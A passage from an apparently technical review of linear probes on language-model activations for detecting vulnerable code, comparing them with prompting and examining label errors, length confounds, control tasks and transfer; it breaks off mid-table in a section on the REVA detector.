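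### Accuracy on familiar data

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections* compares probes with prompting on SVEN, the small expert-checked dataset, across nine weakness types and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The probe for each weakness type was trained on about 50 to 150 functions. The prompts described the weakness, gave two vulnerable and two secure examples, and asked for a yes or no answer.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
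|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, no examples in the input | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Linear probe on compressed activations | 72% | 76% | 78% |
| Small neural network as probe | 72% | 77% | 80% |

The probes are clearly better than prompting, but the size of the gap is uncertain. When prompted, the 14B model gave no usable answer in 27% of cases, which lowered its accuracy. About 55% of its usable answers were correct. The probes' accuracies for individual weakness types are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten test functions per type and 90 in total. With so few, an accuracy of 79% could reflect a true value anywhere from about 69% to 86%. The prompting results are not multiples of 10%, so they probably come from a larger set of functions.

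The paper's appendix also reverses the results for compressed and uncompressed activations, so those two rows may need to be swapped. The split was random, with no stated rule for keeping pairs or projects together.

Wiryadi's split kept each project entirely in either training or testing. On 152 Python functions from SVEN, the probes reached an AUC of 0.77–0.85 and an accuracy of 72–77%, while prompting the same models gave an accuracy of 49–52%. The probes' advantage over prompting therefore doesn't depend on having the same project in training and testing.

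A probe's accuracy may depend on the type of flaw. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*, the 14B model's probes classified 70–100% of functions correctly for the four types found mainly in Python code, such as SQL injection. For two types common in C, out-of-bounds reads and null pointer dereferences, they classified 60% correctly. Wiryadi's preliminary probes for types found mostly in C and C++ did no better than chance.

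In an earlier study, *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how complex a function is, using measures such as the number of independent paths through it. Wiryadi also cites the study, incorrectly, as an example of probes that classify vulnerabilities. *LPASS* used the probe results to decide how many layers to remove from two language models, BERT and Gemma, and then fine-tuned the models to detect vulnerabilities, so its detection scores come from text-trained detectors. The table gives the scores for the models with all their layers.

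| Dataset | BERT: accuracy on weakness type | BERT: F1, vulnerable or not | Gemma: accuracy on weakness type | Gemma: F1, vulnerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | 78.2% | 96.1% | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| BigVul | 82.4% | 95.9% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86.1% | 99.2% | 88.1% | 99.5% |

Removing 8 of BERT's 24 layers reduced its accuracy on weakness type by at most half a percentage point, so the probes seem to be useful for choosing where to cut the model.

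The detection scores are misleadingly high compared with the F1 of around 20% that Ding and colleagues measured on PrimeVul, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues tested on far more vulnerable functions than secure ones. In their detailed results for Gemma on DiverseVul, the model flagged 97% of the 8,675 functions labelled vulnerable, but also 46% of the 1,000 labelled secure. Flagging every function would have given an F1 of about 95%, almost the same as Gemma's 96%.

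A more serious problem is that most of the functions Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues list under a weakness type must be ones that PrimeVul labels secure. They list about 163,000 PrimeVul functions under ten types, but PrimeVul contains only 6,968 vulnerable functions. Each function probably took the weakness type of the commit it came from, whether or not the function itself was vulnerable. The split was random, so functions from one commit could also be in both the training and test sets. The models may have learned to recognise projects and files more than flaws.

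Other work looks at individual neurons. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign Python packages to find neurons that help or hinder three language models in detecting malware. Strengthening the helpful neurons and suppressing those that hinder detection could raise accuracy, and doing the reverse pushed the models toward giving the same answer for everything. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. Changing the neurons provides stronger evidence than a probe does, because it shows that the models use them. But malware is written to do harm, so the result may not carry over to accidental flaws.

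### Where the probes' labels come from

The table lists the data behind each study and the faults from the previous section that could affect it. *LPASS* is included for comparison.

| Study | Training data | Source of labels | Split | Test data | Exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mixture of Linear Corrections* | SVEN, nine weakness types | security fixes, checked by experts | random | other SVEN functions | related code in both sets |
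| Wiryadi | SVEN, four Python weakness types | security fixes, checked by experts | by project | SVEN; disclosed vulnerabilities from PatchEval | few wrong labels in SVEN; flaws that depend on other functions |
| Melo and colleagues | DeltaSecommits, SVEN and PreciseBugs, all C | security fixes | pairs kept together | same datasets | wrong labels; the same project in both sets |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | 1,000 C and C++ pairs, many from PrimeVul | half security fixes, half confirmed by running the program | by project | same pairs, in turn | some wrong labels |
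| Sternfeld and colleagues | prompts with small random changes | functional and security tests on the resulting code | random, within each model, language and weakness type | other changes to the same prompts | near copies in both sets |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | DiverseVul, BigVul and PrimeVul | security fixes | random | same datasets | wrong labels; related code in both sets |

Melo and colleagues describe the SVEN dataset as synthetic, while Wiryadi describes it as containing functions from before and after a fix. Ding and colleagues found few wrong labels in it. Its weakness is its small size, since a few hundred functions expose a probe to little of the variety in real software.

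Labels from running code avoid many of the mistakes of labels based on commits, but they have limits too. Half of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs come from vulnerabilities that someone has reproduced. This confirms that the program had a flaw, but not that the flaw is recognisable from the one function in the dataset. Sternfeld and colleagues' tests check the generated code directly, but each covers one type of weakness. Their split can also put two prompts that differ by a single character in different sets, so the probe could do well by memorising which parts of a prompt are sensitive to changes.

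### Why freezing the model does not correct the labels

The language model is frozen, so wrong labels don't change its activations, but the probe still learns from those labels which direction in the activations to treat as a sign of vulnerable code.

The difference in means shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a share *η* of the functions labelled vulnerable are actually secure, and let *μ*ₘ be their average activation vector. The measured difference is then

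(1 − *η*)(*μ*ᵥ − *μ*ₛ) + *η*(*μ*ₘ − *μ*ₛ).

If the mislabelled functions are like any other secure functions, as they are when labelling errors are purely random, the second term is close to zero. The difference then gets shorter but keeps its direction, and with enough data the probe is as good as before.

However, the errors in vulnerability datasets are not random. Many mislabelled functions are in the dataset because a developer edited them in a security commit, like `picture_page` in the earlier example, which gained an error page. If such edits often add error handling, the second term points from code with error handling toward code without it. The probe then partly measures missing error handling, even in functions that never needed any.

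Wrong labels also affect the test. If 40% of the pairs in a test contained no real flaw, a probe that responded only to flaws would do no better than chance on those pairs and would rank about 80% of all pairs correctly. Melo and colleagues measured 87–88%, but they give no error rate for the labels in DeltaSecommits. If that rate were as high as the 40% that Chen and colleagues found in DiverseVul, their direction would have to be responding to something besides flaws.

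### Why a probe might still do better

A linear probe on activations of 3,168 numbers, the size given in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*, has 3,169 trained parameters, whereas fine-tuning can change billions. A probe is therefore plausibly less able to memorise a dataset's quirks, but none of these studies tests this by training a probe and a fine-tuned model on the same wrong labels and comparing them on reliable ones. Any such advantage also depends on the amount of training data. With only 50 to 150 functions, 3,169 parameters are more than enough to memorise every label.

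Paired data should help because the project's style cancels out when the probe's direction is computed as a difference in means. It is less clear how much this helps when the probe scores a single function, because the style is still part of that function's activations. Wiryadi's results on SVEN provide a small test, in which the probes worked on functions from projects that were not in the training data.

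The language model has also learned from far more code than any vulnerability dataset contains, so its activations may represent things that a small dataset could not teach. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested part of this idea by training a simple classifier on word frequencies, using the same split as for their probes. The classifier ranked 73% of pairs correctly, while the probes on six language models ranked 81–82% correctly, although function length contributes to both results. They did not train a probe on the same kind of network with random weights. That comparison would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from what the model has learned.

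If learning from more code were the main reason, one might expect better models to have better probes. Probe accuracy did rise with model size in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*, but it hardly changed across the eight models Melo and colleagues tested. Cichoń and Dmitruk found within-pair ranking accuracies of 76–83% across 67 models that varied much more in size.

Test material can also leak through the language model's own training. Most of the functions in these tests have been public for years, so the model may have seen them and their fixes. Splitting the probe's data by project cannot prevent this.

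### Control tasks

Researchers can test how much a probe can memorise by training it on meaningless labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced these tests, called control tasks, in 2019 for probes on ordinary language. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. No general rule links the words to their labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it does almost as well on the control task as on the real task, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

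Linear probes on code can need a control task as much as larger probes do. When there are fewer training examples than numbers in each activation vector, a linear probe can almost always fit their labels perfectly, whatever those labels are. This is true of the probes in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*, and the paper reports no control task for them. Their accuracy on test functions is still evidence of a real signal, but only if no test function is closely related to a training function.

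As a control, Cichoń and Dmitruk shuffled the labels, retrained the probe and tested it on other projects. It ranked 42–50% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. This makes it unlikely that an error in the procedure produced their result with the real labels. But it does not measure memorisation as Hewitt and Liang did, because memorising the shuffled labels would not help the probe on new functions whose labels are unrelated to them.

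A closer equivalent for code would be to give every project a random label and apply it to all of that project's functions. A probe that recognises projects would score well on a random split without using any information about security, but should fall to chance when the data is split by project. Melo and colleagues argue that their design meets the purpose of a control task because they compare code within one language and one weakness type. This stops a probe from using either as a clue, but their split can still place the same project in both the training and test sets, and they did not test how much their probes gain from recognising it.

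## What the probe responds to: the flaw, the patch or the length

A security fix usually changes more than a function's security. The repair of `read_picture`, for example, adds two lines and an `if` check. A probe trained on such pairs could score the vulnerable version higher because of the flaw, the missing check or the shorter text, and its within-pair ranking would be the same in all three cases. Cichoń and Dmitruk, and separately Melo and colleagues, each tested probes on at least a thousand pairs and tried to rule out length.

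### Verdicts that repeat across a pair

Cichoń and Dmitruk first examined the models' written verdicts. They used five published sets of pairs (PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul and SecLLMHolmes) and built a sixth with 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions. Of these, 1,756 come from PrimeVul, 1,408 from ARVO (a collection of vulnerabilities that researchers can reproduce by running the program) and 2,541 from other commits that fixed a CVE.

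They tested seven models on samples from all six sets. They tested another 61 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from the new set. Each model judged every function three times without seeing the other version, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows results on the 1,000 pairs for five of the seven models, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

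| Model | Both flagged | Both cleared | Correct | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 5% | 11% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 18% | 25% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 27% | 18% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 24% | 21% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41% | 45% | 10% | 3% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder classified almost the same share of pairs correctly, but GPT-5.2 had a much higher F1 because it flagged far more functions. Across all 42 combinations of the seven models and six sets, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which both versions were flagged and 0.16 with the share classified correctly, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A ranking by F1 on balanced pairs therefore mostly reflects how readily each model flags functions.

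Pair-correct has a weakness too, because it treats reversed pairs the same as other errors. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scores 21% on it and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 18%, but Qwen3-8B also reverses far more pairs. After subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones, Opus scores 16 points and Qwen3-8B scores 10.

Technical details of the test mattered much less. Using another language model to interpret the answers, instead of searching them for a fixed phrase, changed the median model's pair-correct score by 0.1 points. Increasing the output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens raised GPT-5.2's pair-correct score by 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

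For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. Flagging functions at random would produce the same result, but 64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that verdicts depend mainly on the text that both versions share. A model might, for example, flag any function that opens a file whose name comes from a visitor, whether or not the function checks the path.

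The models' explanations have a similar problem. *Beyond True or False* (2026) assessed the reasoning of ten models on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. Fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions.

Some pairs cannot be decided from a single function, so it is unclear how much better a model could do. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well human experts do on the same pairs.

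### What a probe finds in the same pairs

For six of the open-weight models, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared four ways of scoring the same 1,000 pairs: the model's written verdict, a linear probe, the probability the model gives to "yes" over "no" when asked whether a function is vulnerable, and an activation oracle. The oracle is a version of the model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about activations.

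| Method | Within-pair ranking, six models |
|---|---|
| Written verdict (ties count as half) | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | 43–52% |
| Linear probe | 81–82% |

The probe had an advantage because it learned from about 800 labelled pairs at a time, while the other methods received no examples. If fixes in these datasets usually add code, the probe can learn that pattern, but there is no reason for a model asked about security to base its verdict on it. The gap in the table therefore shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the vulnerable and fixed versions, but not that the model detects vulnerabilities that it fails to report.

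Calling the shorter version in each pair vulnerable works better than the best probe on any of the 67 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. This rule ranks 91% of the pairs correctly according to the paper's main text, or 87.5% according to its appendix. The lower figure matches the share of pairs in which the fixed version is longer.

### Length and added code

Cichoń and Dmitruk broke the results down by how much each fix changed the code's length, to test whether the probes simply measure length. The last row overlaps with the three above it.

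| Pairs | Number | Probes | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by under 5% | 564 | 72–83%, median 78% | 64% |
| Lengths differ by 5–20% | 319 | 80–89% | 85% |
| Lengths differ by more | 117 | about 85% | about 85% |
| Fix removed code | 125 | 41–64%, median 55% | 45% |

The probes outperform word frequencies on pairs of flawed and fixed code that are similar in length. When a fix changes the length a lot, word frequencies work just as well.

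The first row is weaker evidence against length than it appears. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that length alone scores 50% on these 564 pairs, but their other figures contradict this. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of all 1,000 pairs, so the fixed version must be longer in at least 439 of the 564. Calling the shorter version vulnerable would therefore rank at least 78% of them correctly, as many as the median probe.

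A probe that averages activations over all tokens probably cannot detect a length difference of 1% or 2% directly, but it may detect the content of the extra tokens. In a 1,000-token function, a 5% difference is 50 tokens, which is enough for several lines of new checks. Matching pairs by length makes the probe less likely to measure length itself, but it does not stop the probe from responding to added code.

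The 125 pairs in which the fix removed code are more informative. A probe that responded only to the flaw should do about as well on them as on other pairs, while one that always rated the shorter version as less secure would get every one wrong. The median of 55% lies between these two results, so the probe may be responding to both the flaw and the length, with the two effects partly cancelling out on these pairs.

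A rough calculation shows how large each tendency might be. If a probe ranks 81% of all pairs correctly and 55% of those with removed code, it must rank about 85% of the rest correctly. Suppose the score gap within a pair follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean has one part *s* that always favours the vulnerable version and another part *a* that favours whichever version has less code. Then

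- *s* + *a* = 1.02, which gives 85% when the fix adds code
- *s* − *a* = 0.13, which gives 55% when the fix removes code

so *s* is about 0.57 and *a* about 0.45. Without the effect of added code, the probe would rank about 72% of pairs correctly. The same calculation for word frequencies gives 62%, with nearly the same value of *a*. On these assumptions, the probe depends on added code about as much as the word counts do, and its advantage comes from something else.

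This is only an illustration, since it assumes that removing code affects the score as strongly as adding it, although the two kinds of fix may repair different flaws. The 55% also has a margin of error of about 9 points because it is based on only 125 pairs.

### How the training data set the direction of the length effect

Detectors trained on the text of code can depend on length in the opposite way. In PrimeVul's training data, 0.3% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.4% of the longest fifth. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT, the small language model from the earlier section, on PrimeVul and compared it with a rule that ranks functions by length alone.

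| Detector | AUC on single functions | Within-pair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Longer function is more suspicious | 0.81 | 14% |
| CodeBERT | 0.84 | 42% |

CodeBERT ranks single functions only slightly better than the length rule does, and in most pairs it ranks the fixed version as more likely to be vulnerable. To test whether length was the cause, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer, and added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version without changing the vulnerability. The share of pairs CodeBERT ranked correctly rose from 12% to 83% when the two versions were equally long, and to 91% when the vulnerable version was longer. The content of the comments also mattered, since comments made only of hyphens raised the share to just 28% at equal length.

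A high within-pair ranking score can mean very little. The reversed length rule, which calls shorter functions more suspicious, would rank 86% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly using only function length, but its AUC on single functions would be 0.19, far worse than guessing.

Whether a detector associates longer or shorter code with vulnerability depends on its training data. Most functions in PrimeVul have no fixed version, so a detector trained on the whole dataset learns that long functions are more often vulnerable. A probe trained only on pairs of vulnerable and fixed versions learns from examples where the vulnerable version is usually shorter. Bian and colleagues found evidence for this in BigVul, where the training data included the fixed version of nearly every vulnerable function. When they removed those fixed versions and retrained CodeBERT, its within-pair ranking fell from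 60% to 48%.

A probe trained on pairs could therefore score long functions too low when it is used on ordinary code. Cichoń and Dmitruk do not report how well their probes classify single functions, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

### Good rankings and poor judgments of single functions

Melo and colleagues measured both abilities in eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. Their C code came from the datasets DeltaSecommits (1,618 pairs), SVEN (423 pairs) and PreciseBugs (4,101 pairs).

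On DeltaSecommits, their difference-in-means direction ranked 87–88% of pairs correctly from layer 3 to layer 23 of a 28-layer model, before falling to 70% at layer 27. The other two datasets gave results within 2 points. Larger and smaller models averaged about the same.

The direction hardly changed between layers 3 and 23, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993, where 1 means identical. Early layers mostly represent individual tokens and the tokens near them, so a simple feature, such as an extra `if`, may be enough to rank many of the pairs. Comparing the results with word frequencies on the same pairs would help test this.

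On single functions, the linear probe's AUC peaked at about 0.65, and a small neural network did no better. Probes on the same activations were much better at distinguishing types of weakness, with a median AUC of 0.88 for separating vulnerable functions of two different types, such as buffer overflow and SQL injection. Code that builds a database query looks quite different from code that copies memory, whether or not either is secure.

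Melo and colleagues also tested directions learned from one family of weakness on pairs from other families. On average, the directions ranked 84% of these pairs correctly, but only 70–75% when injection flaws were involved. The families seem to have something in common, which could be either insecurity or the typical form of a fix. Many fixes for memory errors and information leaks add a check, while fixing an injection flaw often means building a query or command differently.

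### How 87% and 0.65 fit together

Large differences between functions can hide a consistent difference within pairs, as an earlier example showed. To see how large they would have to be here, suppose the score has three parts:

score = shared part + effect of the flaw + small individual variation

The shared part reflects things like the project and the function's purpose. All parts that vary are normally distributed, and the unit is the standard deviation of the score gap within pairs.

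1. To rank 87% of pairs correctly, the average gap between a vulnerable function and its fix must be 1.13, because 87% of a bell curve lies below 1.13 standard deviations above its mean.
2. In two unrelated functions, the shared parts differ. If the shared part has a standard deviation of *τ*, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(1 + 2*τ*²).
3. An AUC of 0.65 requires the average gap to be 0.385 of these larger standard deviations, so 1.13 / √(1 + 2*τ*²) = 0.385. This gives a *τ* of about 1.9.

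The shared part therefore varies about twice as much as the gap within pairs. With the best threshold for balanced data, such a detector would classify 61% of functions correctly. It would flag both versions in 38% of pairs, clear both in 38%, classify both correctly in 23%, and classify both incorrectly in 1%. With a threshold that allows 0.5% false positives, it would find about 2% of vulnerabilities.

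These numbers illustrate the relationship. They are not an estimate for a particular probe, because the 87% comes from a difference in means on unmodified activations and the AUC comes from logistic regression on activations compressed to 50 numbers.

The calculation also explains part of the gap between probes and written verdicts. A probe's score can rank two versions that are both above the threshold, but two verdicts of "vulnerable" are a tie. If this detector gave only yes or no answers, and ties counted as half, its within-pair ranking would fall from 87% to 61%, not far above the 50–57% that Cichoń and Dmitruk measured for verdicts. However, the form of the answer cannot explain the whole gap, because the probability of "yes" can also rank two flagged versions, and it did no better than chance.

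Someone who has both versions of a function, for example before and after an edit, can use the ranking directly.

### What a correction for length can exclude

In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the fixed version is longer 87.5% of the time, while Melo and colleagues report that vulnerable code in DeltaSecommits is 20% longer on average. These findings could both be true of similar data, since a few fixes that delete large blocks can make the vulnerable versions longer on average even if most fixes add a line or two. Melo and colleagues do not give the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version is longer.

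If the datasets do differ, testing each study's probes on the other's pairs would help show whether the probes rely mainly on length, because a probe that did would rank most pairs backwards. Neither study reports this test.

Melo and colleagues corrected for length by estimating how activations change with the logarithm of a function's length and subtracting that effect. The best AUC for each model was then 0.64–0.66, almost the same as before. The probes are therefore unlikely to have separated single functions merely because vulnerable ones were longer.

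The length correction is less informative about pairs, because Melo and colleagues give no corrected figure for the 87–88%. It also removes only the average effect of length across many functions. The tokens that a security fix adds differ from average ones because they often include an `if`, a comparison and an early return, and a probe can still respond to these after the correction.

### Security, added checks or both

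The results fit a mixture of signals better than any single one. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes did little better than chance when a fix removed code, so added code clearly matters. But length and common words do not fully explain the results, because the probes outperformed word frequencies by 14 points on pairs of similar length. The remaining signal could be security or a feature of fixes that word counts miss, such as where a new check appears.

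*PatchCon* (2026) describes a detector trained on pairs of text samples. Its score fell clearly when a fix added boundary checks to a Linux function, but it failed on another fix that added a check for a null pointer. These two cases suggest that the detector doesn't treat every new check as a sign of security, though there is only one example of each kind of fix.

The other study, *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026), used code written by a model. It had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same Python programming tasks several times and paired secure answers with vulnerable ones. For unsafe deserialization, where a program loads untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code, only 10% of the secure answers added a check, while 71% used a safer function instead. Probes still classified at least 71% of the answers correctly for each of the five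 weakness types, including this one.

Added checks cannot explain that result, but the probe might be responding to the names of particular functions. The labels came from CodeQL, which looks for known dangerous patterns, and a probe could learn to recognise the same patterns. The reported accuracy is also probably somewhat too high, because Yan and Yao chose the best version of each probe using the same data they used to measure its accuracy.

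### Tests that could separate the explanations

Small changes to `read_picture` would affect a probe's score differently depending on what the probe responds to. The last three columns show how the score should change if the probe responds only to security, only to checks, or only to length, with shorter code scored as more suspicious.

| Change to the vulnerable version | Still vulnerable? | Security | Checks | Length |
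|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the check on the path | no | falls | falls | falls |
| Reject names of more than 100 characters | yes | same | falls | falls |
| Add two lines of comments | yes | same | same | falls |
| Replace the code with one call to a library function that refuses outside paths | no | falls | same | rises |

Ordinary pairs resemble the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The second row is the most useful for distinguishing a response to security from a response to checks, because `../../../etc/passwd` has only 19 characters and would still get through. Bian and colleagues mention that they did not make a comparison using such edits, which look like fixes but leave the flaw in place. Their experiment with comments corresponds to the third row, but they ran it on text-trained detectors, not probes.

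Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may reflect code changes in general, because one version in every pair is older than the other. Pairs from ordinary refactoring, in which developers reorganise code without changing what it does, would provide a broader test. If the direction also separated code before and after refactoring, it could not be specific to security. Melo and colleagues found little suitable data for C, and a dataset for the related language C++ has only 16 examples.

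Training probes only on pairs of similar length would also help. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained theirs on all pairs and used the 564 pairs of similar length only for testing, so the probes could learn from large differences in length. Many of the 564 fixes still add code, so it would be better to balance the training data so that half the fixes add code and half remove it.

Another kind of test is to change the activations and observe what the model does. Cichoń and Dmitruk leave open whether moving activations along the probe's direction would change a model's verdict. In a related experiment, Yan and Yao shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations toward secure code while it was writing code, using either the difference in means or the probe's weights. The table shows the share of answers that CodeQL flagged when they applied the shift to a whole layer.

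| Weakness type | No change | Difference in means | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 33% | 29% | 33% |
| Cross-site scripting | 55% | 24% | 27% |
| Code injection | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| Improper certificate validation | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 65% | 39% | 59% |

Each row covers only 51 to 70 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The difference in means had a large effect on two weakness types, and the probe's weights on only one. The direction that best separates secure from vulnerable code therefore may not have much influence on what the model writes.

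Yan and Yao found a similar mismatch when they switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. How well a probe worked on a head's output was unrelated to how much switching off that head changed the model's preference for secure code.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2026) also used a difference in means to steer models, and reported more secure code on several benchmarks. They wrote their own pairs of secure and insecure examples, which in principle lets researchers keep length and the number of checks constant.

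If intervening on a direction made a model's code more secure, that would not show that the direction represents security. A direction that only made the model add more checks would have the same effect on much of its code. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether the model adds the checks a function needs or adds them everywhere.

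## Transfer to unseen weakness types, projects and later code

If a probe has learned something specific to its training data, its accuracy should fall on other data. Researchers have tested this on code that differs from the training data in weakness type, project or age.

### Unseen weakness types

Wiryadi ran the most direct test of new weakness types. The probes were trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions from SVEN, covering path traversal, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Wiryadi then applied them, without retraining, to the 234 Python CVEs in PatchEval that carried none of the four CWE labels used in training. PatchEval is a benchmark of real disclosed vulnerabilities for measuring how well language models repair code.

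The fix changed a single function in 147 of these CVEs, so comparing the two versions is simple. For the others, Wiryadi matched each changed function with its repaired version and averaged the score gaps, so that every CVE counted once. Another 169 CVEs had at least one of the four trained labels and served as a reference. The last three columns of the table give within-pair ranking on PatchEval.

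| Model | AUC on SVEN | Known types, 169 CVEs | New types, all 234 CVEs | New types, 147 single-function CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

On new types, all five probes beat the 50% expected from guessing by more than the margin of error. But the difference between 0.77–0.85 on SVEN and 61–67% on PatchEval does not measure a loss in performance, because the SVEN scores are for single functions and the PatchEval scores are for pairs. Wiryadi does not report an AUC for PatchEval. If PatchEval's functions differ from one another as much as in the earlier calculation based on Melo and colleagues' results, ranking 64% of pairs correctly would correspond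 to an AUC of only about 0.55.

Comparing known and new weakness types within PatchEval is fairer because the dataset stays the same. The two Qwen models lost about 10 points on new types, while the other three models changed by 3 points or less. DeepSeek-Coder's probe had an AUC of 0.84 on SVEN but ranked only 64.5% of PatchEval's pairs correctly, even for the types it had trained on. Ranking a function against its own fix is normally the easier task, so the change of dataset probably hurt this model's results more than the change of weakness type. In C, where Melo and colleagues tested transfer between weakness families without changing the dataset, ranking accuracy still averaged 84%.

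In all four trained types, outside input reaches a file path, command, web page or database query without proper handling. Many flaws with new CWE labels follow the same pattern, so they are not always unfamiliar to the probe. Wiryadi does not report results for individual types or compare the probe with function length, although fixes usually add code and a probe can respond to the added length.

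The preliminary C and C++ probes performed at chance level. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the weakness types or the small number of examples caused this.

### The comparison with prompting

Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and used the probability of "yes" over "no" to rank the same 147 pairs. The prompts contained no examples, a few examples, or a request to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

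| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Prompt with no examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Prompt with a few examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |

The probe outperformed prompting in every comparison. Its lead was statistically significant on three models against prompts with no examples, on four against prompts with a few examples, and only on DeepSeek-Coder against chain-of-thought prompts.

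DeepSeek-Coder is weak evidence for this. It was the most likely to refuse or ignore the instructions, giving no verdict in 16% of cases without examples and 2% with chain-of-thought. Its 33.6% without examples is also far below chance, so it usually assigned the higher probability of "yes" to the fixed version. Reversing that score would rank about 66% of pairs correctly, more than the probe's 61%. The model's output therefore did reflect the difference between the versions, but in the wrong direction, possibly because an added security check makes a function look more security-sensitive.

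The written answers were much less useful, because the models gave both versions the same verdict in 72–97% of pairs. Wiryadi concludes that activations carry a security signal that prompting misses. The experiment clearly supports this for written verdicts and simple prompts. The evidence is weaker for chain-of-thought prompting, where the probe led by only 3 to 16 points even with the advantage of several hundred labelled examples.

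### REVA

Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, trained a larger probe on PrimeVul, the C and C++ dataset with relatively clean labels, and measured its accuracy on new projects and later code. REVA is meant to check each function as soon as a coding agent has written it. It works as follows:

1. Before any checking starts, language-model agents examine the whole project and write a threat model, which describes the inputs an attacker controls and the role of each module.
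2. For each new function, the system builds a prompt from the code, the threat model, warnings from the static analyser Semgrep, the places that call the function and related definitions from the same file. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which 601 belong to the function itself.
3. An open-weight language model processes the prompt without writing an answer. It stops at the deepest of four evenly spaced layers, which lie between 38% and 85% of the way through the model.
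4. The system keeps only the activations for the function's own tokens. It reduces each one to 1,024 numbers and joins the results from the four layers.
5. A probe with eight attention heads, each with its own learned weighting of the tokens, combines everything into one score.

The probe has 0.57 million parameters, far more than a linear probe. During training it minimises the sum of two terms. The first penalises wrong scores for single functions, and the second penalises pairs in which the vulnerable version fails to score above its fix. A common form of such a ranking term is

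−log sigmoid(*s*ᵥ − *s*ₛ),

where *s*ᵥ is the total for the vulnerable version before the sigmoid and *s*ₛ the total for the secure one. The term is close to zero when the vulnerable version is well ahead and grows when the order is wrong. In testing, the probe scores every function alone.

Lbath and Amini trained on 3,789 pairs and used another 480 for validation. They first measured accuracy by cross-validation, mainly by splitting the training data into fifths and testing on each fifth after training on the other four. They always kept functions from the same commit together. Accuracy was 66.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When they also kept each project in a single fifth, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points across their experiments.

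On PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, which are newer than the training data, accuracy was 60.0%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Lbath and Amini attribute the 6-point fall to the newer code. Later code also tends to come from other projects and may contain a different mix of flaws, which probably contributed to the fall. The earlier figure could also have been somewhat too high, because the researchers chose REVA's design using the training and validation data. When they checked one such choice, the four layers, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

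### What REVA's errors look like

REVA flagged 60% of the vulnerable functions in the test and 40% of the fixed ones. A 40% false positive rate is far too high for a detector used on its own, since most code is secure.

We can also infer from the published figures how REVA treated the two versions of each function. The table compares these figures with those for the invented detector from the previous section, which ranked 87% of pairs correctly but had an AUC of only 0.65 on single functions.

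| Outcome for a pair | REVA on GLM-5.3-Flash | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|
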